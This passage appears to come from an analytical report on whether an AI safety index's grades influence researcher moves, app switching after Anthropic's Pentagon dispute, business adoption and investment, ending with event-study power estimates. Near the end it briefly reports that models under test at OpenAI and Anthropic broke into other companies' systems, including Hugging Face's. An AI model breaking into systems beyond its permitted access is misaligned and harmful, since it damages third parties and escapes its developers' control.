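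Researchers also follow colleagues. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, two other AlphaFold researchers soon joined him. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, found a more general tendency for firms that had already attracted more workers to keep attracting more. In their model of American job moves from 2010 to 2022, a firm that had attracted twice as many AI workers as another went on to attract slightly more than twice as many new ones, compared with slightly less than twice as many in other kinds of work. A developer that gained an early hiring advantage from its reputation for safety could therefore keep benefiting from it after applicants had stopped thinking about safety.

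Computing power doesn't seem to be enough to keep researchers, since Google DeepMind has Google's computers and still lost ground. It may matter more to people at start-ups. Two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab left for OpenAI in January 2026, although their start-up had raised $2 billion, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*

The best sign that a safety reputation matters to staff is the movement from OpenAI to Anthropic. Both companies offered valuable shares and work on leading models, so these explain less of the movement between them than they would of moves to or from Google DeepMind. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that people with a background in safety research tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or return. This suggests that reputation influences a minority of researchers who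 care a lot about safety, even if most choose an employer for other reasons.

Ethics also seldom seems to come first for people starting out in computing. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States to rank what mattered in a job. Of the six named considerations, pay had the best average rank (2.31) and ethical concerns had the worst (5.01). Many respondents feared not finding a job, so experienced AI researchers with several offers might rank ethics higher.

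Some respondents to the same survey had applied to a company linked to one of their ethical concerns. The researchers showed them examples of what the company had done, and 55% said this made them less likely to apply. That is a substantial response to the kind of information a rating provides, but respondents gave up nothing by saying so in a survey about ethics. About a fifth of those whose plans didn't change said that prestige and pay outweighed their concerns.

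### Resignations over safety

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the best-rated developer, and urged other researchers to consider their position. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and concluded that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully accepted how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

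Nolan notes that OpenAI had received most of the earlier public criticism from departing researchers. Coxon's resignation shows that a good rating doesn't keep everyone who cares about safety, but this isn't necessarily a failure of the rating. The index grades a company against a fixed standard, and a C+ is hardly an endorsement. Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly supported parts of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The index's reviewers evidently had similar doubts, since they gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety, though its higher overall grade partly hides this.

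The number of safety resignations is a poor measure of how safe a company is, because it also depends on whom the company hires. Suppose two developers have 1,000 researchers each. At the first, 300 would be willing to quit over safety, and 2% of those do so in a year. At the second, only 50 would be willing, but 6% of those quit. The first developer has six resignations and the second has three, even though staff willing to quit over safety were three times as likely to do so at the second.

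Many employees leave quietly, perhaps because they want to work in the industry again or have signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Others stay and try to change things from inside. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. A published grade probably has little effect on an employee's decision to leave or stay if they already know how the company works.

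### Less risk or faster progress

People disagree about whether high ratings attracting skilled researchers would be good. Supporters argue that the most careful developer can do the most good if it also builds the most advanced models. Coxon describes a similar belief at Anthropic, where staff think no competitor would act as responsibly. Each researcher who leaves a careless developer for a careful one also slows the careless one.

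The argument against this is that most of these people make AI more powerful. Zeki's figures cover research scientists and engineers of all kinds, and give no evidence that many work on safety. If the careful developer moves faster as a result, its competitors may take more risks to keep up. The good safety grade would then have added to the race between developers, which the rater wanted to slow.

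Even attracting safety specialists could increase risk. Suppose ten safety researchers move from a careless developer that has 20 to a careful one that has 100. The careful developer's safety team grows by 10%, while the careless developer loses half of its team. If most of the danger comes from the careless developer, the move could leave the public worse off. Published research can help every developer, but *Pathways to AGI* argues that insights from Anthropic's safety research would have limited direct effect on OpenAI's models.

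Following the ratings therefore seems a better idea for researchers who build models than for safety specialists, whose departure may leave nobody at a careless company to raise problems. Specialists have less reason to stay if managers ignore them or employ them mainly to look responsible. It is hard to tell from an overall grade how much influence safety staff have, so a specialist would need to ask people who have worked there.

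### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, an unusually public dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department gave customers a reason to think about safety. The department wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost its contract on 27 February, and *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026) reports that the department also blacklisted the company. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then made its own deal, replacing Anthropic on work worth up to $200 million, and that some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT.

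Consumers responded within hours. US downloads of Claude doubled in two days, rising by 37% on Friday 27 February and by another 51% on Saturday, and Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US App Store. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday. These figures come from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published by the app-data company Sensor Tower.

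But Claude had already been climbing quickly before it lost the contract. It ranked 124th on 28 January and had risen roughly 100 places by 22 February. The last 20 or so places are the hardest to gain, because the most popular apps have far more downloads, so the dispute probably still mattered a lot. As a rough comparison, US downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose by only 9%.

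The effect on ChatGPT was much smaller than the uninstall figure suggests, and Lee doesn't say how many people normally uninstall it. Its daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday but were only 2% lower than the week before, so much of that fall may have been due to the weekend. ChatGPT also had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude, so if 1% of them had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

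Lee's data end on 3 March, so they can't show how many of the new users stayed. They also don't show that people were responding to safety. President Trump had attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company", and some people may have downloaded Claude to oppose him or the Pentagon. Anthropic also released a feature around this time that let people import their saved information from other chatbots.

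A rating is unlikely to produce the same response as this event, because the difference between a C+ and a C is far less vivid than two direct competitors making opposite choices about the same contract. The news also covered the event heavily, and switching apps took a minute.

Anthropic's overall score in the index hardly changed, going from 2.67 to 2.66. The reviewers considered the company's whole record, not just the one memorable refusal that consumers had rewarded. Claude was reportedly still in use in American military operations in April, according to S&P Global (2026). In July the Future of Life Institute reported that its reviewers had criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school.

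### Business customers

Anthropic's refusal in its dispute with the Pentagon might have made it seem more trustworthy to companies, but the Pentagon had designated it a security risk, which gave businesses that wanted government contracts a reason to avoid it. A judge later temporarily blocked the designation.

Ramp, which helps businesses manage their spending, publishes the share of its customers that pay each AI developer. In February 2026, Anthropic was 11 points behind OpenAI. From March to April, Anthropic's share rose from 30.6% to 34.4%, while OpenAI's fell from 35.2% to 32.3%. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concludes that businesses had "shrugged off" the government's threat.

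Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic's share had quadrupled over the previous year. That is an average growth rate of about 12% a month. Another month at that rate would have raised the share from 30.6% to 34.3%, almost exactly the reported figure, so the refusal isn't needed to explain Anthropic's growth in April. OpenAI's fall that month was a sharper break from its trend, since its share had been nearly flat over the year, but it came more than a month after the Pentagon deal.

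Ramp's figures count the businesses that pay each developer, regardless of how much they spend. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of businesses that pay Anthropic or OpenAI pay both. A company that pays both and came to distrust OpenAI could move most of its work to Anthropic without changing either developer's share.

Some customers seem willing to switch products over price. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey of people who use AI assistants, 20% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would move to a competitor if the price rose by a quarter. So if customers ignore safety grades, it probably isn't because they feel unable to leave.

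Refusing the Pentagon's terms cost Anthropic little directly. Its annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) passed $30 billion in early April, according to Latin Post's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026). Even if the entire $200 million had been due in one year, it would have been less than 1% of that revenue. A smaller developer, or one more dependent on government work, might find a similar refusal much harder to afford.

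### Investment in high-rated and low-rated developers

Investors value the two best-rated developers highly, but revenue can explain this even if they have no interest in safety. Nolan wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's was $24 to $25 billion in April.

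Money may also improve a company's grade. A rich developer can hire more safety researchers, pay outsiders to test its models and employ somebody to answer the institute's survey. So even if high-rated companies consistently raised more money, that wouldn't show that investors were rewarding safety.

Several developers don't depend on investors who could respond to an AI safety grade. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud can draw on profits from large advertising or online shopping businesses. Li and colleagues report that Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, projected capital spending of $175 to $185 billion for 2026, nearly double the previous year's figure. An investor who dislikes Google DeepMind's grade can sell Alphabet shares, but would also give up a stake in Google's search engine.

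Start-ups are a better test because they need new money. Verdict reports that Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion in April 2025 without having released a product. Investors may have been paying for its emphasis on safety, or for the reputation of its founder, Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist. Thinking Machines Lab reached a valuation of $12 billion, also before its first product, and Verdict attributes this to its founders, who had come from OpenAI.

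Clearer evidence would come from documents that give a grade as a reason for a decision. A shareholder resolution could refer to the index, an insurer could charge low-rated developers more, or a government department could refuse to buy from a company rated below a C. Any of these would show that the people involved had read the rating, but not that it had changed their minds. A shareholder who already opposed a company might cite a low grade to support their case.

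For their planned share sales, Anthropic and OpenAI will each have to give investors a prospectus describing the risks to their business, perhaps including the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. Investors may rely on that document more than on a letter grade, since a company can face legal trouble for misleading them. Once the shares trade publicly, researchers will be able to see whether the price changes on the day a new edition of the index comes out.

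### Testing what happens when new grades appear

An event study tests whether something changes unusually around a given date. To look for effects of the AI Safety Index, a researcher could collect each developer's job applications, departures or app users for the month before and the month after a release. Every company gets its new grade on the same day, so a difference-in-differences analysis would have to compare companies whose scores rose with companies whose scores fell. The researcher should use changes in scores rather than the scores themselves, because a repeated result, such as Anthropic coming first again, will surprise few people.

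With so few companies, only a huge effect would be detectable. If monthly applications to a developer vary by chance with a standard deviation of 20%, the change from one month to the next has a standard deviation of 20% × √2, or about 28%. In July 2026 Meta was the only one of the eight returning companies whose score rose, so a researcher would have to compare Meta with the other seven. The standard error of that comparison is 28% × √(1/1 + 1/7), or about 30 percentage points. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or about 85 percentage points here. Good reviews made roughly that much difference over bad ones on Mechanical Turk, but Meta's grade had risen only from a D to a D+.

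If the split were more even, with scores rising at four companies and falling at five, the standard error would fall to about 19 points and the smallest detectable effect to about 53. Averaging over several editions would make smaller effects detectable, but detecting an effect of ten points would take about 28 editions, or 14 years at two a year. By then, the companies and the index would probably have changed a great deal.

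Studies that can detect small effects use many more companies. Li and colleagues found that when a firm moved one standard deviation closer to the center of the network of AI job moves, its value the next year was about 2.3% higher. Their standard error was 0.7 points with 3,329 firms, and it would be more than 13 points with nine firms and equally noisy data.

Other news would also make the effect of a grade hard to isolate. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) lists 26 dates between October 2024 and September 2025 on which OpenAI released or changed a ChatGPT product, so a four-week window would contain about two of them. ChatGPT Pro and the video generator Sora came out in December 2024, the month of the first index. Shorter windows avoid some of this news, but people rarely change jobs within a few days of reading a grade.

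The effect of the July 2026 edition would be especially hard to isolate. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other companies' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. If applications to OpenAI had fallen in August, these disclosures would have been a more likely cause than its slightly lower score.

A randomised experiment would be much more informative. A website that lists jobs at AI developers could show the index's grades next to the vacancies to a randomly chosen half of its visitors. Both groups would see the same companies and pay and have read the same news, so any difference in where they applied would come from the grades. If 5% of visitors normally applied to a given developer, showing its grade to 10,000 people and hiding it from another 10,000 would be enough to detect a rise to about 5.9%. The experiment could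 measure what people do after seeing a grade, but researchers would still need a survey to find out how many applicants ever see one.
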